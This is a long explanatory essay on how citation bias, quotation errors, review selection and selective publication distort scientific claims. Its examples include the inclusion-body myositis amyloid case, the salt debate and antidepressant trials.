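To find out how much the citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who made supportive statements also cited comparable critical findings available at the time. When he recalculated the scores, five of the six neglected papers became authorities alongside the supportive ones. He concluded that the claim owed its authority to citation bias and that, without that bias, belief would have been evenly balanced.

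The simulation supports the first conclusion better than the second. Adding arrows to a paper tends to raise its score, whatever the citing author writes about it. An author who cited one of the critical papers only to dismiss its methods would still add to its authority. The simulation shows that attention would have been more evenly divided, but how far readers should have believed the claim depends on the data. Three independent laboratories almost completely failed to find the molecules, which might have justified more doubt than an even split suggests.

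### Grants and information cascades

Greenberg also looked for the claim in grant proposals. He requested 27 funded proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, which released nine. Eight of them contained citation bias or citations that misrepresented their sources. Of 23 citations to primary data, 20 were to the supportive papers, two misused the 1993 study of five patients, and one acknowledged critical results. One applicant wrote that the precursor builds up early in the disease, "justifying our focused investigation of Aβ", and cited two papers. One paper had offered this only as a hypothesis, and the other had called it likely. Greenberg had no rejected proposals for comparison, so he could not tell whether the distorted citations helped applicants win funding.

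He suggested that the belief might be an information cascade, which forms when people do better by accepting the prevailing view than by relying on their private knowledge. In a standard example, researchers judge a claim one after another. The claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each researcher runs a private test that is right two times out of three. Each hears the earlier researchers' verdicts but not their test results.

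1. The first researcher's test is positive, so the first verdict is "true".
2. The second researcher's test is also positive, and the second verdict is the same. A negative result would have left the evidence even, and we assume that the second researcher would then have trusted it and answered "false".
3. The third researcher's test is negative. But the first two verdicts reveal two positive tests, which put the odds at 2 × 2 = 4 to 1 in favor. The negative test only halves that to 2 to 1, so the third verdict is also "true".
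4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have answered "true" whatever the test showed, and so learns nothing from that verdict. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone who comes later.

A hundred people may now agree because of two test results. The first two tests are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine. Otherwise they disagree and cancel out, and the next two researchers start afresh. One cascade in five therefore settles on the wrong answer, even though everyone reasons correctly. If all hundred had shared their test results, the majority result would almost never have been wrong.

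The model fits the later authors better than the original ones. Askanas and Engel's laboratory was not following anyone, and it had contrary results of its own. The critical evidence was also not private. Anyone could have looked it up, though Greenberg thought many authors did not know about it. He also pointed to incentives that the model leaves out. Negative results are harder to publish and leave their authors little to write about afterwards. Grant reviewers want a strong hypothesis based on the published literature, and a researcher who wins money for one has a reason to read the results as confirming it.

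In theory, a cascade is fragile because a little public evidence can outweigh the two tests it rests on. Greenberg doubted that this holds in medicine, where claims can persist after researchers have contradicted them. He noted, as evidence for a cascade, that a few papers in his network had a very large share of the links. This is weak evidence, because well-known papers attract more citations in most fields, whether or not their claims are sound.

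### Weak points in the study

Greenberg used judgment to classify the texts, and he acknowledged that people can reasonably read a sentence in different ways. When The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, discussed the study, one commenter recalled that researchers in the early 1970s had proposed classifying citations by purpose but gave up, partly because so many citations are ambiguous.

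This matters more for whether an author "diverted" a source, which is often debatable, than for how many times a paper was cited. But Greenberg also had to decide which papers were critical. In his review he lists the two from Askanas and Engel's laboratory among three reports that precursor RNA is abnormally present in patients' muscle fibers. Another reader might have called those two mixed. Even without them, four critical papers remain that hardly anyone cited and that no one had rebutted in print.

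Greenberg also had a stake in the outcome. In the same review he favored a rival explanation, that the nuclei of muscle fibers break down, which one of his own studies had helped revive. His knowledge of the field helped him notice the missing papers, but he may also have been inclined to judge the amyloid papers harshly. An independent team could test this by classifying the same sentences. *Distortions in Scientific Literature* (Dong, Huang and Zhou, 2018) repeated the analysis, but it used the same network, so it could not show whether Greenberg had chosen and classified the papers well.

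The network may also exaggerate how far the field agreed, because it contains only papers that discuss the claim, and a researcher who thinks amyloid is irrelevant has little reason to mention it. Two months before Greenberg's study appeared, a University of Kentucky researcher commented on Alzforum that there was "still substantial resistance within the field" to the amyloid theory, and that many researchers believed the disease was purely inflammatory.

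Readers of Greenberg's study dropped some caveats too. The Scholarly Kitchen reported that four papers received 94 percent of citations, but that figure covers only citations to primary data. The four received about 30 percent of all 675 citations. The blog also mistakenly placed the amyloid in the muscles of Alzheimer's patients, and Dong and colleagues, in the title of their own paper, called the muscle disease papers "Alzheimer's Science Research".

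### What became of the claim

Askanas and Engel's group continued to defend a role for beta amyloid. *Novel demonstration of amyloid-β oligomers in sporadic inclusion-body myositis muscle fibers* (2010) reported small clusters of the protein in patients' fibers, of a type many researchers consider toxic in Alzheimer's disease. The group was more cautious about what drives the disease. Askanas and Engel (2011) wrote that how degeneration and inflammation each contribute "remains unsettled". A review by Askanas, Engel and Nogalska (2015) still discussed beta amyloid 42, as one of several proteins that accumulate.

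Other specialists increasingly think that inflammation comes first. *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* (Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues, 2015) weighed both accounts and favored one in which immune cells injure the fibers and overload their system for clearing damaged proteins, after which amyloid builds up and worsens the damage. It also described a survey of the proteins in patients' muscle that had detected no fragments of beta amyloid, though the technique may not have been sensitive enough. *Emerging therapies in idiopathic inflammatory myopathies*, a 2025 review, says that the main cause is still under debate and that several lines of evidence suggest inflammation comes before degeneration. One difficulty for that view is that suppressing the immune system with drugs has not helped patients.

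The original claim combined several ideas that now have different levels of support. Specialists still accept that amyloid is present in some fibers, and *The Role of Muscle Biopsy in the Era of Modern Genomic Medicine* (2026) lists it with two other proteins among the features of the disease. But it may be uncommon. *Cytotoxic immune cells do not affect TDP-43 and p62 sarcoplasmic aggregation* (2023) cites studies that found deposits in 0 to 0.4 percent of fibers. The idea that beta amyloid starts the disease remains unproven.

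Some authors still argue for the hypothesis much as they did before 2009. Another 2023 review, *APP in the Neuromuscular Junction for the Development of Sarcopenia*, suggests a role for the precursor protein, partly because animals engineered to overproduce it develop similar damage.

Greenberg studied a claim he already had reasons to doubt, and did not map the citations to a well-supported claim for comparison. His results show how badly citation can mislead a field, but not how often it does. Finding that out requires checking citations selected without regard to whether they look suspicious.

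## How often citations and news reports misstate their sources

Since the 1980s, researchers have sampled citations from journals and checked whether the sources support the claims. A citation is a quotation error if its source does not say what the citing author claims, even if the author used no quotation marks. Misspelled names and wrong page numbers don't count.

Most researchers grade these errors as major or minor. A major error seriously misrepresents the source. In an early study, published in 1985, De Lacey and colleagues gave the example of a claim that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. The sources cited for it never mentioned the syndrome. Their example of a minor error, which doesn't undermine the author's main point, was a reference to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

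### One quotation in six

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in medical writing from 1984 to 2022. They estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations were wrong and that 8.0 percent had major errors. The total includes some secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another source. The error rate did not improve over that period, and a journal's prestige poorly predicted its accuracy.

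The rate varies widely between settings. The average has a fairly narrow 95 percent confidence interval, from 14.1 to 20.0 percent, because 46 studies together give a good estimate of an average. But the prediction interval, the range where the rate in a new setting would probably fall, runs from 5 to 46 percent. "One in six" is therefore a reasonable figure for medicine as a whole but a poor guide to any particular journal or specialty.

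Ten years earlier, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the rate at 25.4 percent. The fall to 16.9 percent came from a change in counting. Most of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, but authors cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. An article that cites 100 references 156 times and makes 26 errors has an error rate of 26 percent per reference but only 17 percent per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 2015 result per quotation, they got 17.0 percent.

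The new method may correct too much. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations for 22 studies, and the average error rate was 12.7 percent in those studies and 21.5 percent in the other 24. One likely reason is that some of the original researchers recorded at most one error per reference. Multiplying their reference counts by 1.56 adds quotations to the total without adding the errors in those quotations. The true rate could be nearer one in five, and Baethge and Jergas also think their figure is more likely too low than too high.

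These rates don't directly measure how often authors drop caveats. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) lists as a minor error the statement that blood levels of retinol, a form of vitamin A, had no association with cancer. The cited study had looked only at breast cancer. Yet this error might seriously mislead a reader who wanted to know about lung cancer. Other omissions may not count as errors. "Addiction is rare in patients treated with narcotics" repeats the title of Porter and Jick's letter almost word for word, so a checker could easily mark it as accurate.

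There is also little firm evidence about how much harm quotation errors do. Baethge and Jergas cite an earlier study by Baethge of papers quoting psychiatric research. Of the wrong quotations in that study, 21 percent were highly important to the citing paper's message, 74 percent were of intermediate importance, and 5 percent were negligible, so most of the errors were in statements that mattered to the paper's argument.

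### Why the rates differ

The figures from psychology are similar. In *The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (2024), Cobb, Crumly and colleagues checked 3,347 claims about earlier research in 89 articles from eight leading journals. They judged that 81.2 percent were accurate, 9.3 percent left out important nuances, and 9.5 percent completely mischaracterized the research.

In one article, the authors left out a nuance when they wrote that joint replacement is a risk factor for chronic opioid use. In the study they cited, more than a third of patients who took opioids before a knee replacement were taking them six months afterward, but only a small fraction of the other patients were. In another article, the authors completely mischaracterized a study by citing it as evidence that first-generation Latino immigrants take fewer risks than later generations. The researchers had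 looked for that pattern and reported no evidence of it.

A check of briefs that the American Psychological Association had submitted to courts found that 7 percent of citations completely misrepresented the research and another 20 percent omitted key qualifiers.

*Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025) reports a much higher rate, 44.8 percent, from a systematic review of over 1,400 papers. It attributes part of the problem to memory. Authors who want to cite correctly may confuse two sources, remember only the gist of a paper, or believe a claim because they have seen it so often. For example, someone who remembers only the gist of Porter and Jick's letter will probably remember the word "rare" but forget that the patients were hospitalized.

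That rate is hard to compare with the others, because results depend heavily on which sources researchers choose. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, list studies that each tracked citations to a single publication and found error rates from 7.8 to 98 percent. The 98 percent figure is for citations to a commentary criticizing the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of observational studies. Almost everyone who cited the commentary indirectly presented it as support for using the scale. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of this kind, since researchers may have picked a publication after noticing that others misquote it.

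Reported error rates also depend on whether researchers count quotations or articles. Some report the share of articles with at least one error, which is much higher than the share of quotations that are wrong. If each quotation has a 16.9 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an article with ten quotations has an 84 percent chance of containing at least one error.

Wakeling and colleagues avoided some of these problems by putting the same questions to authors in every discipline. They emailed 127,928 corresponding authors, showed each a real citation of their own article, and asked whether it was appropriate. Of the 2,648 who responded, 16.6 percent said it was not. The rate ranged from 13.1 percent in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4 percent in engineering, but the differences between disciplines were not statistically significant. This suggests that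 much of the variation between earlier studies came from their methods. In response to a separate question, 8.1 percent said their article contradicted or had nothing to do with the claim it was cited to support, which is close to Baethge and Jergas's rate of major errors.

Only about 2 percent of the cited authors responded, partly because email filters blocked many of the invitations, and those who did may have had stronger feelings about citations than most. About a quarter thought the citing authors had oversimplified their work, but 43.7 percent of that group still called the citation appropriate. One wrote that "there's obviously more nuance than their statement but it's good enough". Another complained that the citing authors had presented a strong correlation as causation.

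Oversimplification was most common in citations that gave background (27.2 percent) and least common in those for methods, data or tools (15 percent). An author who leaves out part of a method may soon find that it doesn't work, but simplifying a sentence in an introduction has no such consequence.

### The telephone effect

An author can learn about a finding from the original paper or from someone else's description of it. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, studied whether this affects accuracy, using software to compare far more citations than people could check by hand. They measured the "fidelity" of a citation as follows:

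1. From about 42 million papers with full text, they selected sentences that gave background and ended with a citation to a single source.
2. In each cited paper, a language model picked out the sentences that stated results or conclusions.
3. Another model, trained on pairs of sentences that people had rated, compared the citing sentence with each of these. It gave 1 to sentences making completely different claims and 5 to sentences making the same claim.
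4. The highest score became the citation's fidelity, since the citing author had presumably meant the sentence that matched best.

This produced about 13 million pairs of sentences, most of them with scores around 3.5. A low score does not necessarily mean that a citation is wrong, because authors also lose points for summarizing broadly. Caveats can be lost even in pairs with high scores. In one pair that scored 4.147, the citing authors turned an association into possible prevention. The cited researchers had found that playing music and talking to a baby before birth was "associated with a broad reduction in autistic-like behaviors", and the citing authors wrote that it "might prevent" autistic traits.

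Fidelity was higher when authors cited their own work, recent papers, papers in their own field and papers that were free to read. This fits the idea that people describe a source more accurately when they know it well or can easily open it. Fidelity was lower when the first author was more senior. Cobb and colleagues found no such relationship, but their sample was only 89 articles.

Chen and colleagues looked for a telephone effect, named after the game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. They matched about 50,000 pairs of papers by year and field. Both papers in a pair cited the same claim from an original paper, A, but one cited only A, while the other also cited an intermediary, B, which itself cited A. Papers that cited the intermediary scored 0.06 points lower for fidelity to A. Their fidelity also tended to be lower when B had described A poorly.

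The difference of 0.06 is tiny, only 1.5 percent of a scale that spans four points. By comparison, the music example and the weaker match that Chen and colleagues print beside it differ by 1.33 points, over twenty times as much. But the comparison covers only one intermediary, so it does not show how much a claim changes when it passes through five or ten.

It also can't show that the intermediary caused the loss. Authors who cite B may not have read it, and authors who cite only A may have learned about A from a review they didn't mention. Misclassifying papers in these ways would make a real effect look smaller. But authors who cite both papers may be covering more literature and summarizing all of it more loosely, which would lower their scores even if they had read A carefully. B and the later paper may also describe A similarly because both use it for the same purpose. An experiment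 could settle this by giving writers the original paper and randomly choosing which of them also see someone else's summary.

Copied mistakes are better evidence that authors rely on intermediaries. Chen and colleagues mention a 1983 study in which Robert Broadus examined papers that cited a well-known sociology book. Of these papers, 23 percent contained the same error in a reference, which their authors are unlikely to have made independently. Someone who copied the reference may still have looked up the book and read it. *Telephone Games* describes a case from psychology, the use of the inverse efficiency score, which combines people's speed and accuracy on a task. Most researchers who used the score relied on earlier users' opinions of it. Many credited the wrong papers with inventing it, and others justified it by citing papers that did not support its use.

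### Fewer hedges around much-cited papers

Sentences that cite a paper also tend to hedge less when the paper is highly cited. Researchers looked at about a million biomedical papers, each cited in at least ten sentences, and counted how many of those sentences contained "may", "could" or "might". For papers that did not mainly describe methods, the share fell from almost 9 percent among the least-cited to 5 percent among the most-cited. For methods papers, it fell from 5.5 to 1 percent. Citations made soon after publication contained more hedges than later ones.

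We would expect this from Latour and Woolgar's scale, but it doesn't show whether the added certainty was justified. If other laboratories confirm a finding, authors have good reason to drop "may" and cite the paper more often. If authors only copy one another's confident wording, the caveat disappears even though nobody has learned anything new. Authors may also prefer to cite strong results, in which case the famous papers needed fewer hedges from the beginning.

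Counting hedges can't show whether authors become more certain because of new evidence or because a claim has been repeated. Repetition does not always remove doubt. The hedging rate for one paper on cancer stem cells rose from 5 percent four years after publication to 15 percent after ten, as researchers raised new questions about its clinical use. But Greenberg's muscle disease papers show that authors can come to state a hypothesis as fact without new data. A better test would follow findings that other teams later tried to replicate. If authors become more certain because of evidence, hedges should disappear faster around the findings that held up.

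Hedges are also only a rough measure of certainty. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), trained readers rated how certain scientific findings sounded. The number of hedges explained only about 30 percent of the variation in their ratings (a correlation of 0.55). A sentence can express strong doubt without a hedge, as in "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship."

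### From the paper to the news

Health claims often reach the public through university press releases. In 2014 Sumner and colleagues compared 462 releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. They found exaggerated advice to readers in 40 percent of the releases and exaggerated causal claims in 33 percent. Of the releases about animal research, 36 percent exaggerated what the findings meant for humans.

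News stories mostly followed the press releases. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 percent of the stories did too, compared with 18 percent when the release did not. Anyone writing about certain findings may be prone to exaggerate them, so the comparison does not prove that the releases misled the journalists. But much of the exaggeration was already in the releases.

Pei and Jurgens found that US news stories sounded less certain about scientific findings than the papers' abstracts did, which seems to point the other way. They trained a language model on their readers' ratings and used it to compare 6,586 findings in abstracts with news descriptions of the same findings. The difference remained after they adjusted for factors such as the field, the journal and the length of the sentence. A certainty distortion, a change in expressed certainty when a writer means to keep the meaning,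 can therefore make a claim sound weaker as well as stronger.

Journalists were especially likely to make numbers vaguer, perhaps writing "roughly" instead of giving the exact figure. They also expressed more doubt about how likely or how large an effect was. But they tended to leave out phrases such as "we suspect", which scientists use to express doubt about their own interpretations. News stories also sounded about equally certain whichever journal a finding came from, even though abstracts in prestigious journals sounded less certain than those in other journals.

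Both results can be correct because the studies measured different things. Sumner and colleagues looked at what a text claimed, such as that one thing causes another or that a result in mice applies to people, while Pei and Jurgens looked at how certain the text sounded. A journalist who turns "coffee drinkers had 23 percent fewer strokes" into "coffee may prevent roughly a quarter of strokes" has added two hedges and an unsupported causal claim.

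Pei and Jurgens probably also missed some of the worst distortions. They matched sentences by the words they shared, so their comparison would usually have excluded findings that a journalist had completely rewritten. And they compared the news with abstracts, where scientists may already have left out limits given in the full paper.

### Proposed repairs

Baethge and Jergas collect the usual advice that authors should read the papers they cite, avoid citing a review for someone else's finding, and put each reference directly after the claim it supports. The advice for editors and referees is to check a few quotations in every manuscript, which need not take long. If 8 percent of quotations have major errors, an editor who checks ten at random has a 57 percent chance of finding at least one such error, which would justify asking the authors to check the rest.

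People have given this sort of advice for decades, and the error rate has not improved. This shows that advice is not enough, but it is weak evidence against the checks, since many journals may never have carried them out. A journal could test the checks by applying them to a random half of its accepted manuscripts and comparing the errors in the two halves after publication.

Authors could also quote the supporting passage in a note. An author who had to copy out Porter and Jick's sentence about "hospitalized medical patients" would be more likely to notice that it did not describe people at home, and so would the reader. Quoting would also make it harder to cite a paper that never mentions the subject. But an author might pick a confident sentence from the abstract and leave out the limitations three pages later.

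Micropublications, the computer-readable claim records proposed in 2014, would store such links. Each record identifies who made a claim and links it to the statements, data and methods that support it, and to any challenges. A program can then report when a chain of citations ends without reaching data. The proposal demonstrated the format on published examples but did not show that it would make authors more accurate. Someone who misunderstands a paper will enter the wrong link, and each record takes time that the author might rather spend on something else.

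*MyCites* proposes a way to mark and report inaccurate citations after publication. Cited researchers are the obvious people to report them, but few do. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 46.4 percent of respondents had seen an inappropriate citation of their work and done nothing, while 11.3 percent had taken some action, usually by writing to the citing authors. An easier way to report errors might prompt more reports, but researchers who benefit from being cited have little reason to complain about a mistaken citation.

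Software could do some of the checking, though AI has also added a new kind of error, references to papers that do not exist. An audit described in *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (Price, 2026) found such references in about one in 277 papers indexed in PubMed in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Fabricated references are still far rarer than quotation errors and much easier to catch, because a program only has to search for the title. To catch a quotation error, it has to find the relevant passage and judge whether the passage supports the claim. Baethge and Jergas think AI may help with this, but they warn that a system that learns from the published literature may also repeat its errors.

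## Review articles and the negative results they miss

Someone who cites a paper may have read only its abstract, but a review article's author is supposed to read the important work on a topic and report where the findings conflict. A good review can therefore restore caveats that other authors have dropped. If a review leaves them out, it can hide them from everyone who relies on it, as the four reviews at the center of Greenberg's beta amyloid citation network did. How much of a disagreement a review preserves depends partly on what kind of review it is.

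### Three kinds of review

In a narrative review, an expert chooses which papers to discuss and explains how they fit together. The expert can describe who objects to what and why, but can also leave a dispute out, and readers usually can't tell how the expert chose the papers. In a systematic review, the reviewers state where they searched and their criteria for including studies, then list every study that qualified. Readers can find the negative studies on that list even if the conclusion hardly mentions them. In a meta-analysis, which is often part of a systematic review, the reviewers also combine the results into one number.

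That number is an average, usually weighted toward the larger studies, and it hides disagreement between them. Depression researchers often express a treatment's effect as the difference in improvement between treated and untreated patients, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of patients' scores). If one trial finds an effect of 0.6 and an equally large trial finds none, the average is 0.3. Two trials that each find 0.3 have the same average, so a doctor who sees only the average can't tell whether the trials agreed.

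For this reason meta-analysts also report I², roughly the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not explain. *The Depression Conundrum and the Advantages of Uncertainty* (2017) discusses a meta-analysis of 117 psychotherapy studies with an average effect of 0.67 and an I² of about 70 percent. Readers can see from the I² that the studies disagree, but not whether the therapies, the patients or the quality of the research made the difference. A narrative reviewer could at least have discussed these possible causes.

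Explicit rules also leave room for judgment. *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression* (2005) compares several reviews of the same few trials. One team pooled five of them, found an effect size of 0.26 and concluded that a large benefit was unlikely. Another team called the same evidence inconclusive. Some later reviewers left out a negative trial of fluoxetine (Prozac), which had only 30 patients, a mix of inpatients and outpatients. Leaving it out may have been reasonable, but a reader who sees only their conclusion will not know that the trial existed.

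### What happens to the papers a review covers

McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, found that most papers lose citations after a review covers them. They analyzed 5.9 million articles from 1990 to 2016 and counted as reviews only those in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to summarize a field. They estimated that a first citation in a review cut an average article's later citations by about 11 percent a year. Among the articles that reviewers actually covered, the median loss was nearly 40 percent per review, although about 30 percent of them gained citations.

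Papers probably lose citations after a review covers them because authors cite the review instead. This does no harm if the review states the papers' limits, but if it omits them, later authors have fewer references to lead them back to the evidence. McMahan and McFarland adjusted for the usual rise and fall in a paper's citations and for how likely a review was to include it. Review authors may still tend to choose papers just as interest in them peaks, which would exaggerate the drop.

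They also looked at which papers authors cited together. Before a review, a topic usually consisted of several tight clusters of papers with a few links between them. Afterward, authors cited the papers in a cluster less often with one another and more often with a few central papers, many of which had previously linked the clusters. After a 1996 review of insect populations, for instance, authors connected work on geography and evolution with new genetic methods, but less often cited a cluster of papers on interactions between species together.

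McMahan and McFarland argue that reviews suppress many of a specialty's internal discussions and conflicts. Their data on which papers are cited together support this only indirectly, because two papers cited together may agree or disagree. The change was also small, with clustering falling 0.07 standard deviations more after about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles than after similar articles published elsewhere.

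### Two literatures on salt

In a divided field, reviewers can reach opposite conclusions by summarizing different studies. Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, examined the dispute over the claim that populations would have less heart disease, fewer strokes and fewer deaths if everyone ate less salt. Supporters point out that salt raises blood pressure, while opponents reply that very low intakes may do harm that could cancel the benefit. Of 269 reports published between 1978 and 2014, 54 percent supported the claim, 33 percent contradicted it and 13 percent were inconclusive. The odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high if the two reached the same conclusion.

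The reports included ten systematic reviews, which together drew on 48 studies. If one review included a study, the chance that another did too was 27 percent, or 15 percent for randomized trials. Reviewers who concluded in favor of the claim had included, on average, 44 percent of the supportive studies, compared with 23 percent for the other reviewers. Those who concluded against it had included 42 percent of the contradictory studies, compared with 14 percent for the others.

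This doesn't prove that reviewers chose studies to suit their views, since a neutral rule that happened to select mostly supportive studies would also lead to a supportive conclusion. Some studies covered the general population and others only people with heart failure, so reviewers with different questions had good reason to choose differently. But someone who read just one of these reviews would not have learned that another team had reached the opposite conclusion from largely different evidence.

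Primary studies and commentary also leaned in opposite directions. Among reports of primary studies, 27 supported the claim and 34 contradicted it. Among comments, letters and narrative reviews, 106 supported it and 51 contradicted it. Counting reports is crude, and the commentators may have had good reasons to discount some of the studies. Trinquart and colleagues cite an assessment that found flaws in nearly all of 26 observational studies of salt that could have reversed their results. Still, a reader who relied on the commentary would have thought that most of the studies supported the claim.

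In a commentary on the salt analysis, Ioannidis (2016) warned that even large randomized trials often fail to settle such disputes. He wrote that believers in the benefits of beta-carotene sometimes kept citing the original claim as if the trials that refuted it had never happened.

### From 52 negative trials to four

The salt reviewers could have found the studies they left out, but other results never reach reviewers, and usually nobody can count how many. Antidepressant trials can be counted because companies have to register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to win approval for a drug. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) compared the agency's records of 105 trials with what appeared in journals. The FDA had judged 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative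 or questionable.

| What a reader has | Trials | Still negative |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA's records | 105 | 52 (50%) |
| The trials that reached a journal | 77 | 25 (32%) |
| The same trials, with the outcomes their authors chose to report | 77 | 15 (19%) |
| The same trials, without those whose abstracts claimed success | 77 | 10 (13%) |
| The same trials, without those with milder favorable wording | 77 | 4 (5%) |

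The largest loss came from unpublished trials. Journals published all but one of the positive trials but fewer than half of the negative ones.

Ten more negative trials were reported as positive after their outcomes were changed. Researchers are supposed to name a primary outcome in advance, which is the measurement they will use to judge the treatment. These ten articles left out unfavorable outcomes or presented a secondary outcome as the primary one. This makes a positive result much easier to get. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking significant, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will.

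Another five articles reported the disappointing result but concluded in the abstract that the drug worked. Researchers call this "spin", favorable wording that makes a treatment seem more successful than the main result justifies. One article on a fluoxetine trial described the drug's effect as "significantly more marked than the effect produced by placebo", although the difference had a p-value of 0.10, which misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. Five other abstracts contained milder spin, such as a remark that patients on the drug had done numerically better, and one article without an abstract mentioned a "trend for efficacy" in its discussion. De Vries and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which spin in abstracts of cancer trials made the treatments seem more beneficial to readers.

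That left four articles that plainly reported a failure. Negative trials were also harder to come across, with an average of 32 citations compared with 92 for positive trials.

A careful reviewer can undo part of this by taking numbers from the results section rather than the abstract, which avoids most of the spin, and by searching databases thoroughly enough to find trials that hardly anyone cites. But even the most careful reading of the published articles would not have revealed that the ten altered trials were negative, or what the 28 missing trials had found.

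A common check for missing trials is a funnel plot, a graph of each trial's effect against its precision. If small negative trials are missing, one side of the graph tends to look empty. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows funnel plots for 12 older antidepressants, and none has a visible gap, although 23 of the 74 trials were unpublished. For every drug, the effect was smaller in the FDA's data than in the published data, by between 10 percent (fluoxetine) and 41 percent (nefazodone). Because the difference varied by drug, the missing results could also mislead a doctor choosing between them.

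The negative trials are consistent with the drugs working. For the same 12 drugs, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) gives an average effect of 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records. The median trial had about 148 patients. If half of them take a drug whose true effect is 0.31 and half take a placebo, the trial has about a 47 percent chance of a significant result. About half of such trials should therefore fail even though the drug works, which is close to what the FDA recorded. The missing trials made the benefit look larger, which matters because doctors have to weigh it against the side effects.

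Reporting has since improved. Turner and colleagues found that 47 percent of negative trials of four newer drugs appeared in journals as negative, up from 11 percent for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Advance registration of trials probably helped. Medical journals began to require it in 2005, and a US law followed in 2007. But the newer group contains only 30 trials, and companies could still present failures favorably. The maker of desvenlafaxine published two negative trials as a single positive one by pooling them and handling dropouts differently.

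Psychotherapy research has the same problem, so profit can't be the only motive. In *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*, Driessen, Hollon and colleagues (2015) followed up 55 depression trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found that 13 had never led to a publication. When they added the unpublished data they obtained to the published results, the average effect size of therapy fell from 0.52 to 0.39.

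### How a false claim becomes accepted

In the antidepressant trials, selective publication exaggerated a claim that was probably true. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, used a mathematical model to study what it does to a false one. The model works as follows:

1. Readers start with some degree of belief in a claim, which is in fact either true or false.
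2. A research team tests it. If the claim is false, the test still comes out positive with probability α. If the claim is true, the test comes out negative with probability β.
3. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction of the negative ones.
4. Readers update their belief by Bayes' theorem as though they had seen every result. A positive result multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by (1 − β)/α, and a negative one multiplies them by β/(1 − α).
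5. Teams keep testing until belief rises high enough for the field to accept the claim or falls low enough for the field to reject it.

Suppose that the false positive rate α is 0.2 and the false negative rate β is 0.4. A positive result then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a negative one by 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. Suppose also that the claim is false, and that readers start at even odds and will accept it once they are more than 90 percent confident in it. Teams test the claim 15 times and get the expected 3 positive results and 12 negative ones. Journals publish all 3 positive results and 1 of the negative ones.

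| Published result | Odds in favor | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Positive | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Negative | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Positive | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Positive | 13.5 to 1 | 93% |

The field now accepts the claim, but anyone who had seen all 15 results would put the odds at 3³ × (1/2)¹² = 27/4,096, a probability below 1 percent. Every reader weighs the published evidence independently, rather than following the crowd as in an information cascade, but that evidence is misleading.

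Whether readers become more or less confident in a false claim depends on the share of negative results that journals publish. In 100 tests of this false claim, we would expect 20 positive results and 80 negative ones. Each positive result triples the odds that readers give the claim, and each negative result halves them, so it takes about 1.6 negative results to cancel one positive. Readers therefore need to see about 32 of the 80 negative results, or 40 percent, to offset the 20 positive ones. If they see fewer, the average new paper makes them more confident in the claim, even though most experiments contradict it. Waiting for stronger evidence would then mostly delay their acceptance of the claim, not prevent it.

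When tests are more accurate, journals can publish a smaller share of negative results. With α at 0.05 and β still at 0.4, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim was likely to be accepted unless journals published negative results at least 20 percent as often as positive ones. For the older antidepressants, 11 percent of negative trials were published as negative, which would be too few in either case. True claims are rarely rejected in the model, because most tests of them come out positive anyway.

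One questionable assumption is that readers don't allow for the missing results. Readers seldom know how many are missing, but one who knew that journals published only 1 in 12 negative results would treat each positive paper as weak evidence for the claim, multiplying its odds by about 1.26, and each negative paper as strong evidence against it, multiplying them by about 0.21. After the same four papers, that reader would give the claim a probability of about 30 percent instead of 93.

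Real teams may also lose interest in a claim that keeps producing mixed results, and abandon it before the field accepts it. Journals may become more willing to publish a negative result once most people believe the claim, because the result is then surprising. Nissen and colleagues found that this shift greatly reduced the number of false claims accepted. They suggest it may have happened with the theory that animals prefer symmetrical mates, where the first papers all reported strong effects and negative results became more common later.

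Richard McElreath and Paul Smaldino modeled scientists testing many hypotheses at once and concluded that selective publication can sometimes help, partly because researchers otherwise crowd into questions whose answer is probably no. Nissen and colleagues object that readers in that model know only the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones. If a claim starts at even odds, then with the error rates used above, one negative result lowers the odds to 1 to 2, whereas three positive results and four negative ones raise them to 27 to 16. The difference is −1 in both cases. Hiding some negative results may help readers who have only the difference, but it doesn't help readers who have both counts.

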